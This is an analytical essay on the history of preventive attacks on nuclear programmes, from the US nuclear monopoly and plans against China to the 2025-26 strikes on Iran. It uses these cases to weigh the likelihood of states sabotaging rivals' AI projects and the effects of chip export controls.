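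*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Pentagon's files, considers moral aversion to starting a war the most important reason why the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. That is hard to establish, because moral aversion was never the only restraint. While the Soviet Union had no bombs, the United States had too few to be sure of winning, and once it had enough, the Soviet Union could hit back. Ridgway's objection is still good evidence that morality mattered, because he made it in private, with no public to impress.

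### What Bertrand Russell proposed

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, was the best-known advocate of threatening the Soviet Union. Between 1945 and 1948 he feared that a war between two nuclear powers would destroy civilisation. He wanted the United States to use its monopoly on atomic weapons to make Moscow accept an international authority to control them, by threatening war if necessary.

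Scholars disagree about whether Russell advocated preventive war. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that he publicly espoused a form of it. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* replies that he proposed a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Russell added to the dispute by contradicting himself. In the early 1950s he denied having supported preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he said that he had. The second article attributes the contradiction to mistakes in his later accounts, which made him look as if he had something to hide.

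On the evidence, Russell did not want an unprovoked attack and hoped the Soviet Union would give way. But he said in 1959 that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. He was therefore willing to accept a preventive war if the threat failed. MAIM's supporters are in a similar position when they say they want the threat of sabotage rather than sabotage itself, although sabotage is far less severe than atomic war.

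### American plans against China, 1963–64

The American deliberations about China are the best documented of the three cases. In 1988 McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, dismissed them as talk. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that officials did much more than talk, and that Bundy led the effort.

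The US government was divided about how much a Chinese bomb would matter. In January 1963 Bundy told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that it would be "intolerable". Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, made the first thorough study of the question that year and reached almost the opposite conclusion. American weapons could hit China but Chinese weapons could not hit the United States, so he expected China to remain cautious and to use nuclear weapons first only if its territory was under serious attack. He thought the bomb would bring China prestige but would not change the balance of military power in Asia. Kennedy probably never saw the study.

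Other officials thought Johnson was too relaxed. Bundy expected far greater political consequences than Johnson did. George Rathjens, of the government's arms control agency, argued that the United States would suffer more than China from losing two or three of its largest cities, and that destroying the Chinese programme would discourage other countries from building bombs.

American intelligence was also poor. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was far from complete, when it was only months away from producing enough uranium for a bomb. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed that the test site could be ready within two months, but the CIA still expected no test before 1965. On 15 October, the day before China exploded a uranium bomb, the agency's scientists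 predicted a test within six to eight months.

These mistakes would have mattered in an attack. Johnson thought a sabotage team might destroy Baotou, but suspected China could never finish Lanzhou. A raid on Baotou alone would have missed Lanzhou, the plant that made the bomb's uranium.

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options that included sabotage, a naval blockade, conventional air strikes and a single tactical nuclear weapon. In September the son of Taiwan's leader offered commandos for a raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could really fly so far into China without being shot down. The Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing in December, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

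In April 1964 Johnson completed a study of direct action. He estimated that a successful attack would delay China by four or five years, by which time it would probably have rebuilt its plants underground and behind stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He thought covert action was the most politically feasible option if the United States could hide its role, but he preferred to keep even that in reserve in case China attacked a neighbour.

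The United States hoped that the Soviet Union would help stop China's nuclear programme. The Soviets and the Chinese had quarrelled, and the Joint Chiefs believed that Soviet cooperation might make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and replied that countries became more restrained once they had nuclear weapons and that those without them shouted the loudest.

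On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that a Chinese nuclear test was preferable to an unprovoked American attack, and he agreed. They would consider attacking China's nuclear sites only if fighting with China broke out for other reasons. Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador again ten days later, and the ambassador treated the Chinese bomb as inevitable. Johnson was also running for re-election as the peace candidate and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam.

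Within weeks of the test, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara suggested that heavy bombing of North Vietnam should be accompanied by attacks on China's nuclear sites. In 1965 U.S. Navy officials proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. Burr and Richelson conclude that forecasts that a nuclear China would be cautious proved far more accurate than Kennedy's fears, and that an attack would have done much more harm than good.

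### The Soviet threat to China, 1969

By 1969 China had been a nuclear power for five years. It had a few dozen warheads at most and no missile that could reach Moscow, but its arsenal was growing. The crisis began on 2 March, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small river island that both countries claimed. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, argues that Mao Zedong meant to deter Soviet aggression with one limited attack. But Soviet leaders concluded that if China would attack when it was so much weaker, it might do anything.

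The Soviet Union struck back on 15 March, then offered talks while also making threats. In Mandarin radio broadcasts, it described the range of its rockets as unlimited. In June, Soviet bombers practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. Chinese leaders dismissed the early threats as an empty show of strength.

Two events in August changed their minds. On the 13th, Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers on the border of Xinjiang, in western China. On the 27th, the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign communist governments how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Nine days earlier, a Soviet diplomat had asked an American official the same question at lunch. The diplomat was a KGB officer, according to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001).

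American officials disagreed about why Moscow had asked the question. The State Department thought the motive was probably curiosity and put the chance of a Soviet attack on China well below 50%. Its analysts pointed out that the Soviet Union could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, that China would rebuild, and that the attack might start a long war. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, took the danger more seriously and doubted that Moscow would ask such things lightly. Historians still do not know whether Moscow was preparing an attack, trying to frighten China, or both.

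If the threat was meant to make China negotiate, it worked. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport in September, and China agreed to border talks. But Chinese leaders then convinced themselves that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By mid-October Mao and most of the leadership had left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. The talks opened that month and ended the nuclear crisis, but a settlement took more than another decade, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino-Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023).

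A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that Nixon had prevented the attack by threatening to retaliate against more than 130 Soviet cities and bases. Gerson found no support for this in the archives, which show that American officials planned to stay neutral.

The crisis has two lessons for MAIM. A threat against a rival's most valued programme can win concessions, though China agreed only to talks and kept its bomb. Such a threat can also frighten the rival much more than intended. Chinese leaders put nuclear weapons on alert just as Moscow was getting the talks it had asked for.

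### Why did nobody attack?

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each explanation contributed in each case. The last column is the least certain because it depends largely on what American officials thought was happening in Moscow.

| Explanation | Soviet Union, 1945–54 | China, 1963–64 | China, 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt that a strike would work | Strong at first, weaker later | Strong | Probably strong |
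| Fear of a wider war | Strong | Strong | Probably strong |
| Moral objection | Strong | Weak | No sign of it |
| Belief that the rival could be deterred | Fairly strong | Strong | Weak |

Doubt that a strike would work only partly explains why the United States held back. It was also reluctant to start a war. Anyone who shared Kennedy's fears would have thought a delay of four or five years worthwhile. And in September 1964 Johnson's advisers were still willing to bomb the sites if war with China came about in some other way, even though the sites would have been just as hard to destroy.

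The approaches to Moscow suggest the same thing, because Soviet help would have made Chinese retaliation less likely and left the United States less isolated, but would not have made an attack more moral. Fear of a wider war is also the only explanation that seems strong in all three cases. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) goes further and claims that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war thought dominance achievable or safe. The report argues against the current American nuclear build-up, so its history warrants some caution, but none of these three cases contradicts the claim.

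Moral objections depended on the target. Attacking the Soviet Union in 1950 would have meant burning dozens of cities. When Kennedy mused about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy a few remote Chinese factories, his officials' objections were mostly practical.

Belief in deterrence made it easier not to strike. The American diplomat George Kennan had argued that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler, and Robert Johnson made a similar case about Mao. But in 1969 China had just attacked the Soviet Union, a far stronger nuclear power, and Soviet leaders still did not launch a preventive strike, so a state could hold back without being very confident that its rival was cautious.

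Three cases are too few to settle this, particularly since all three ended without an attack. Even if each such situation had a 50% chance of leading to an attack, all three would end peacefully one time in eight.

### What is different about AI?

**Faster progress makes an attack more likely.** The Soviet Union needed four years to break the American monopoly and about five more to be able to devastate the United States. China did not deploy a missile that could reach the American mainland until the early 1980s. Governments therefore had time to calm down. Kennedy called a nuclear China intolerable in January 1963, Robert Johnson's reassuring study circulated that October, and his analysis of an attack followed in April 1964, after about six months' work. If AI were advancing at ten times its ordinary pace, five years' worth of ordinary progress would happen during a six-month study, and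 leaders might have to act on their first, most alarmed impression. But a bureaucracy that needs months to plan a raid may miss its chance.

**Poor visibility could make an attack more or less likely.** In 1964 the Americans could see China's test site but misjudged what its factories were making. The work inside a rival's data centres is even harder to judge, so a government might attack the wrong sites or notice the danger too late. A nuclear test at least made it clear that the rival had the bomb. After China's test, most senior American officials accepted that they would have to live with a Chinese bomb, although the Soviet test in 1949 had strengthened calls for war. AI may offer no equivalent event, so a government could go on believing that it still had time to strike.

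**Governments are much less likely to attack a rival that has a nuclear arsenal.** Every strike that a government has carried out on a nuclear programme was against a country without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had no bombs until 1949 and China had none until October 1964. In 1969 China still had so few that it relied mainly on its enormous army to deter a Soviet nuclear strike. The threat of conventional retaliation still worried much stronger powers. The United States and China can now devastate each other with nuclear weapons. This is probably the largest difference between the early cases and a rivalry over AI today, but it would shrink if AI made the laggard's arsenal look vulnerable.

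**Covert sabotage is easier.** Robert Johnson liked the covert option but doubted that the United States could disguise its help for a Taiwanese air raid. A cyberattack on a training run would be easier to disguise, because it needs no bombers and may look like a fault. It also kills nobody, so it would raise fewer moral objections than anything Kennedy considered, and a government could attempt it without asking a third power for support. The old restraints therefore apply much more strongly to missile strikes than to sabotage.

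**Leaders may not believe they can deter a superintelligent rival.** U.S. officials could accept a Chinese bomb because the United States would remain far stronger. If superintelligence could give one state a strategic monopoly, a lagging state could not count on remaining stronger than its rival. The leading state could, at least while its lead lasted, which gives it a reason to wait rather than strike.

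Burdette and Demelash worry most about a state attacking to remain the only one with a decisive technology, and the American nuclear monopoly is the closest match to that case. The United States had a motive to attack, and for four years the Soviet Union had no bomb. The United States did not attack, partly because it had not yet built a nuclear force that could win a war. The first state to develop AGI might have the same problem in the first months after developing it. But if AI helped it build such a force before its rival caught up, it would have an opportunity to attack that the United States never had.

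## Attacks on nuclear programmes: what they achieved, from Norway to Iran

States have bombed or sabotaged other countries' nuclear programmes many times since 1942. These attacks are the closest precedent for an attack on a rival's AI project, because the attacker usually wanted to stop a dangerous technology before it was ready. The record is a fair guide to how much time an attack can gain and how the target responds, but we can learn little from it about what one great power would risk by attacking another, because almost none of the targets could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

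### Which programmes do states attack?

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) is the main statistical study. It covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Of the features it tested, three stood out as making this more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the target country, and conflicting foreign policy interests.

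The study shows that violent conflict matters but does not estimate the size of its effect precisely. The estimate is 2.845, where zero would mean no relationship, and its standard error of 1.006 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. In 2020 other researchers reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on the same data and got the same numbers. That makes a computing error unlikely but does not show that the pattern would hold in new cases.

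There has since been one new case, Iran, which Israel attacked in 2025. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (January 2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps had argued that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. Israel's 2025 attack came only after the two countries had struck each other's territory in 2024.

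In a working-paper version of their study, Fuhrmann and Kreps report that neither likely retaliation nor international condemnation deterred attackers. This seems to contradict the American and Soviet cases before 1970, in which fear of a wider war was a strong restraint. Fuhrmann himself writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the expected military consequences. The study covers targets without nuclear weapons, most of which could do little harm to their attackers, so it cannot show that nuclear retaliation would fail to deter.

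Outside a war, governments have considered attacking nuclear programmes far more often than they have attacked them. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes between 1941 and 2012, both by Israel. Many plans were never carried out. Egypt planned to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. During the 1994 crisis over North Korea's programme, American officials were prepared to risk a war.

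The rule that states spare the nuclear sites of nuclear-armed rivals has one partial exception. In 1991, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, when Israel already had nuclear weapons. The exception is only partial because the missiles did not come close and Iraq was already at war with an American-led coalition.

### Did the attacks gain time?

Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied whether attacks worked, using 16 cases from 1942 to 2007. They found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important facilities were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, American aircraft damaged many Iraqi nuclear sites but did not strike others because the US government did not know about them.

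The 16 cases provide less evidence than their number suggests, because all the attacks were on the programmes of four countries (Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria) and several hit the same plant. The finding about peacetime attacks rests largely on Israel's two raids, on Iraq and Syria. Israel also chose targets it had a good chance of destroying, since each country depended on a single reactor that was not yet running. An attack on a larger, more dispersed programme would probably achieve less. The data also leave out any sabotage that remains secret.

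The attacks that delayed nuclear programmes the most came long before the target could have built a bomb. But early attacks are also the hardest to justify to other governments, because the threat is still distant. Anyone attacking AI projects might face the same dilemma, since in the model of strikes on computing power, destroying chip factories caused a long delay only if it happened early.

The table summarises the five best-known cases. Most of the delays are contested.

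| Attack | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian heavy water, 1942–44 | A few months per successful attack | Germany repaired the plant, then tried to move its stock |
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Three to ten years, or none in the long run | Iraq began a larger, secret programme |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | At least three to six years | Syria never rebuilt the reactor |
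| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–10 | Almost none to two years | Iran replaced its centrifuges and added more |
| Iran, 2025–26 | About six months | Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |

### Norwegian heavy water, 1942–44

Germany's wartime nuclear scientists chose heavy water for their experimental reactors. A reactor that uses heavy water to slow neutrons can run on natural uranium, and it produces plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. The Germans' only source of heavy water was the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway, so the Allies could delay the whole project by attacking one site.

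British commandos failed to reach the heavy-water plant in 1942. In February 1943 Norwegian saboteurs got inside, blew up the equipment and escaped, but the plant was working again within months. That November, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it. According to Fuhrmann, the bombing set production back by only a few more months. Germany then tried to ship the remaining heavy water home, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing Norwegian civilians.

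The Allies needed four attempts over 15 months to cut off Germany's supply of heavy water, which came from a single plant in Norway. The campaign probably did not affect who got the bomb first, because German officials had concluded by 1942 that they could not build one in time to influence the war. Allied leaders did not know how far Germany was from a bomb, so they went ahead with attacks in which people died.

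This is also the only one of the five cases where the target was a great power. The two sides were already fighting a total war, and Germany had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Osirak, 1981

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and destroyed Israel.

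Israel claimed that the raid had set Iraq back by at least a decade, according to a commentary from the University of Southern California's USC Dornsife. The BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, cites an estimate of three to four years in *The Israel–Iran War*, its favourable account of the later strikes on Iran. France also refused to keep helping Iraq, which Fuhrmann and Kreps count as an indirect benefit of the attack.

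The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded nearly the opposite. She found that Iraq's weapons effort lacked focus before the raid and became far more determined after it. Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, and was nearly able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991. According to *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, the scholars Dan Reiter and Richard Betts also think the raid convinced Iraq's elite that the country needed a deterrent.

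An attack can destroy years of work and still bring the bomb closer. Suppose Iraq was ten years from a bomb and the raid destroyed three years' work. At the old pace, Iraq would then have needed 13 years. If it doubled its pace in response, it would have needed only 6.5, so the raid would have advanced the bomb by 3.5 years. An attack backfires if:

proportional increase in pace > work destroyed / work that remained before the attack

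In this example, Iraq would need to increase its pace by more than 30% to get a bomb sooner than it would have without the raid. If it had been only one year from a bomb and the raid had still destroyed three years' work, it would have had to more than quadruple its pace. The danger of provoking a greater effort is therefore largest for early attacks, which weakens the case for them.

Braut-Hegghammer has the stronger case. Iraq's programme was much larger in 1991 than in 1981, and Osirak was a poor place to make bomb material in secret because international inspectors monitored it. But Saddam Hussein might have expanded the programme even without the raid, particularly during his long war with Iran, so we cannot know how much of its growth the raid caused.

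### Syria, 2007

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at Al Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, because an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would cause "severe blowback". Israel carried out the bombing itself that September.

Few leaders condemned the attack. Syria did not retaliate, which was easier for its president, Bashar al-Assad, because Israel did not publicly admit responsibility until 2018. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide the evidence from inspectors. American officials cited by the BESA Center thought a new reactor would take three to six years to build and another year to produce enough plutonium for a bomb. Syria never built another reactor, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war.

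The attack on Syria is the clearest success in the record, but the conditions for it were unusually good. Syria had one secret building that it could not replace without foreign help, and Assad had good reason to say as little as possible about it. An American AI company has many sites, replaces its own equipment and would probably announce an attack within hours.

### Stuxnet, 2009–10

Stuxnet was a computer worm that attacked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Journalists and security researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, from the heavier and far more common uranium-238. The worm changed the speed of the motors until centrifuges failed, while sending normal readings to the control room.

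Stuxnet forced Iran to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, which it did within months. American officials reportedly believed that their wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka examined inspectors' data and found much less damage, since Iran's enrichment capacity continued to grow. She argued that the attack may even have helped Iran in the long run by making it protect its facilities more carefully. Her evidence is more persuasive because inspectors collected it independently, while the officials had reason to present the operation as a success. But nobody knows how fast Iran would have expanded enrichment without the worm.

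The need for secrecy limited the damage Stuxnet did. The political scientist Jon Lindsay pointed out that the attackers had to cause failures that looked like accidents, because wrecking the plant overnight would have exposed them. He also argued that such an operation takes so much intelligence and engineering that it mainly helps strong states against weaker ones. Rebecca Slayton, who studies cybersecurity, estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. But she thought both sides valued the outcome at around 100 times what they spent, so the expense probably had little influence on their decisions.

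Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with military force, though American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks. The worm also did not end Iran's enrichment programme, which was far more advanced when Israel bombed Natanz 15 years later.

### The strikes on Iran, 2025–26

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) describes Israel's campaign as a preventive war based on the same reasoning as its earlier raids on Iraq and Syria.

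The attacks damaged much of the programme. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, lists seven affected facilities that had held nuclear material, as well as an unfinished reactor. Another 13 declared facilities were unaffected. Israel also tried to destroy Iran's nuclear knowledge. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* reports that Israeli intelligence selected ten scientists as targets months in advance, then attacked them all at the same time in their homes. Israel also struck two universities and a building that may have held a copy of Iran's nuclear archive.

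According to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme*, American intelligence agencies estimated before the strikes of the 12-day war that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards that it would need nine months to a year. The war therefore added about six months to the estimated time. These estimates measure how long Iran would need once it decided to build a bomb, so they do not predict when it will have one.

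The gain was small largely because Iran's enriched uranium probably survived. Before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium containing up to 60% uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further to roughly 90%. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and uranium enriched to 60% has less than one, so Iran had already removed more than 99% of the unwanted atoms. In February 2026, Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported that the IAEA and Western governments believed most of this uranium was still intact.

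The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first war, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026), only the timing and form of a second campaign had been uncertain. After two months of fighting, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed. Most American strikes had hit conventional forces, and few nuclear targets remained that aircraft could safely destroy. The White House replied that the first war had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities and the second had destroyed the arms industry that protected them.

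These claims are hard to check because inspectors have lost access. Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In a report of 13 November 2026, the agency still could not say where the enriched uranium was or whether Iran had diverted any of it. Tabnak, the Iranian outlet that published the text in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), stresses that this does not prove Iran is building a weapon, and Iran denies that it wants one.

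The evidence on rebuilding is mixed. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair the bombed sites. That suggests the delay may be longer than the intelligence estimate. But Iran could work elsewhere. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) mentions new alarm about a site called Pickaxe Mountain, which President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike. The IAEA does not know the exact location of one enrichment plant that Iran has declared, so it can hardly rule out a secret one.

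Force has not yet produced a lasting agreement either. In June 2026 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which Iran might have diluted its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later, Trump declared it over. That July, American intelligence analysts concluded that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). Iran now refuses to admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and the United States meets Iran's other conditions.

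Although Iran was far weaker than its attackers, it also harmed them and their partners. It blocked traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20% of the world's oil, and its drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

For years Iran had stayed close to being able to build a bomb without building one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) calls the underlying capacity nuclear latency. In June 2025 this capacity gave Iran's enemies a reason to attack without giving Iran a way to deter them. A state close to AGI could be in a similar position, with a project that alarms its rivals enough to provoke an attack but can't yet defend the state. But the United States and China would still have their nuclear weapons during that period.

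### Would an attack on an AI project go the same way?

The nuclear cases give little reason to expect the United States or China to bomb the other's data centres. Israel and the United States accepted Iranian missiles and an energy crisis, but they might not have accepted nuclear retaliation. The statistical predictors also offer little guidance. American and Chinese troops have not fought a war against each other since Korea in the 1950s, which should make an attack less likely. China's autocratic government should make it a more likely target than the United States, but this pattern comes from smaller states and may not apply to either country.

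A short delay would matter far more in an AI race than it did in Iran. Israel wanted Iran never to have a bomb, so a six-month delay did not solve its problem. In AI, a six-month delay could nearly close the gap between the United States and China if the laggard attacked and had enough chips, or nearly double the gap if the leader attacked. An attack that would look like a failure against a nuclear programme could therefore decide the race.

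But if one attack on a nuclear-armed rival were not enough, repeating it would be much more dangerous than repeated attacks on Iraq or Iran were. If each attack carried a 3% risk of nuclear war, five would carry a risk of about 14%. The Allies could keep attacking Norsk Hydro because they were already at war with Germany.

Model weights would probably survive an attack, as Iran's uranium seems to have done. But their owner would still need chips to use them, just as Iran needs centrifuges to use its uranium. An attack on AI would therefore gain time mainly by destroying chips.

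After Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq expanded its nuclear effort. A state that attacked an AI project may be in less danger of provoking the same response. A project six months from its goal that lost six months' work would have to double its pace to finish on time. Iraq could multiply its effort many times over because it started small, but the leading AI companies already buy most of the chips they can get. Pooling the country's chips might double the pace. If it didn't, the victim would be more likely to hide its project or retaliate.

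Greater secrecy would be a serious problem for the attacker. The United States now offers a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear programme, which inspectors used to visit almost every day. If an attacked AI company stopped publishing its results and moved its research to secret military sites, the attacker would know less about its rival just when it most feared retaliation, and might attack again because of a rumour.

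Of the past attacks on nuclear programmes, covert sabotage is the most relevant to great powers. Lindsay argued that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is working, because a state that is afraid to start a war can still do limited damage in secret. Even limited damage could matter if the target is an AI project close to an intelligence explosion.

Such an attack would be hard to prepare in time. The makers of Stuxnet spent years on it and could study a centrifuge design that changed slowly. AI companies change their software and hardware constantly, so a weakness might be gone within months of an attacker finding it. A state with advanced AI could search for new weaknesses much faster, so the leader would have a better chance of sabotaging the laggard than vice versa.

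## What governments have done and said about stopping a rival's AI

The United States has tried to slow China's AI with trade restrictions since October 2022. No great power is publicly known to have attacked another's AI projects, although Americans with government experience now discuss the possibility openly.

### Controls on chips and chipmaking tools

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just under the limits, and the department tightened the rules a year later. Japan and the Netherlands, home to some of the most important equipment makers, introduced controls of their own in 2023. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed.

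President Trump has since relaxed the controls on chips by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds, according to *Sharper* (2026), a collection of work on Chinese AI by the think tank CNAS. The H200 is not Nvidia's best chip, but it is far more powerful than those China could buy legally before. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS argue that the sales threaten one of America's main advantages in AI. Egan and Michelle Nie also want tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, because these limit the chips China can make for years, rather than just those it can buy today. In September 2026 Washington was still debating whether and how to restrict chips or equipment.

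The controls have probably slowed China, but it is hard to say by how much. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. An expert interviewed by Harvard Kennedy School says American policy has slowed the leading Chinese developers but may harm American interests in the long run. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, argues that the controls are becoming less effective and that the American lead has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months. Most measurements put the lead at six to nine months. The size of the gap does not show what the controls achieved, because nobody knows how large it would be without them.

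Chinese models are closer to American ones than would be expected from China's supply of chips. A tenfold American advantage in computing power amounts to a lead of one or two years, which is longer than the measured gap between the models. Chinese developers may be making up the difference with better algorithms, smuggled chips and distillation, or by devoting a larger share of their chips to their best models.

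These substitutes would be less useful in an intelligence explosion, especially if the leader kept its best models secret. A country with a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers, even if its model were just as good. The controls might therefore hold China back most when it had the most reason to fear falling permanently behind.

### Does denial make conflict more likely?

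In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin warns that the American strategy could produce outcomes far worse than the threat it is meant to address. The strategy is to develop AI as fast as possible at home and deny China as many chips as possible, on the assumption that the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage.

The bargaining model shows one way denial could lead to war. In the earlier example, a state with even odds of winning a war today attacks if it expects its odds to fall to 0.1, but not if it expects them to fall only to 0.45. Chip controls therefore cause the war if they lower the state's expected odds from 0.45 to 0.1, but have little effect if its odds would have fallen to 0.1 anyway.

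Supporters of the controls mainly want to preserve the American lead, but a wide lead could also keep the peace, because a leader whose rival is not catching up has less reason to attack. In the example of a leader with a 0.9 chance of winning, war was worth 8 and peace only 4.6, because the leader expected its chance to fall to 0.5 a year later. If chip controls kept its chance at 0.9, peace would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, and it would not attack. But the controls would have to be very effective. If its chance fell even to 0.85, peace would be worth 7.75 and it would attack, unless it feared nuclear retaliation.

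Denying a laggard chips also reduces what it could gain from sabotage, because with very few chips it would struggle to catch up even after a successful strike.

Chip controls therefore make the leader less likely to attack, but could make the laggard either more or less likely to attack. They are probably safest when they begin early and take effect slowly, since the laggard then has time to build its own industry. China has so far responded to American pressure with trade measures, such as limits on rare-earth exports, and has spent heavily on making its own chips. That response to the past four years of controls is reassuring, but a sudden and complete embargo during an intelligence explosion would leave China no time to adapt.

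Taiwan makes the problem worse. A war there would probably stop production at its advanced chip factories, whoever won. The more China depends on those chips, the more it would lose by starting a war. A complete ban on selling them to China would remove that restraint and give China a motive to stop production, because the factories would then supply only its rivals. H200 sales give China some stake in keeping the factories running, since TSMC makes that chip in Taiwan. But China's claim to the island is much older than the AI race, and an invasion would do China enormous harm for other reasons too, so chips may have little effect on its decision.

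### Open discussion of force

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It wanted the government to offer long-term contracts to AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Cipher Brief likewise compares the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan to the race to build the atomic bomb.

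The Commission proposed a way to win the race and did not call for attacks on China's projects. China could still see such a programme as a bid for dominance, and Hendrycks and colleagues have warned that a secret American project would invite attack. The name "Manhattan Project" could also alarm Beijing, because the United States used the original project's weapon three weeks after first testing it.

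CNAS's August 2026 report on AGI deals directly with stopping China. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. Besides the exercise on when and how to intervene, he wants the government to track the inputs AGI would require, prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and discuss AGI with Beijing. None of his nine recommendations calls for an attack.

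Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's suggestion that a state behind in AGI could try to sabotage the leading state's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He describes missiles and bombs as the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation.

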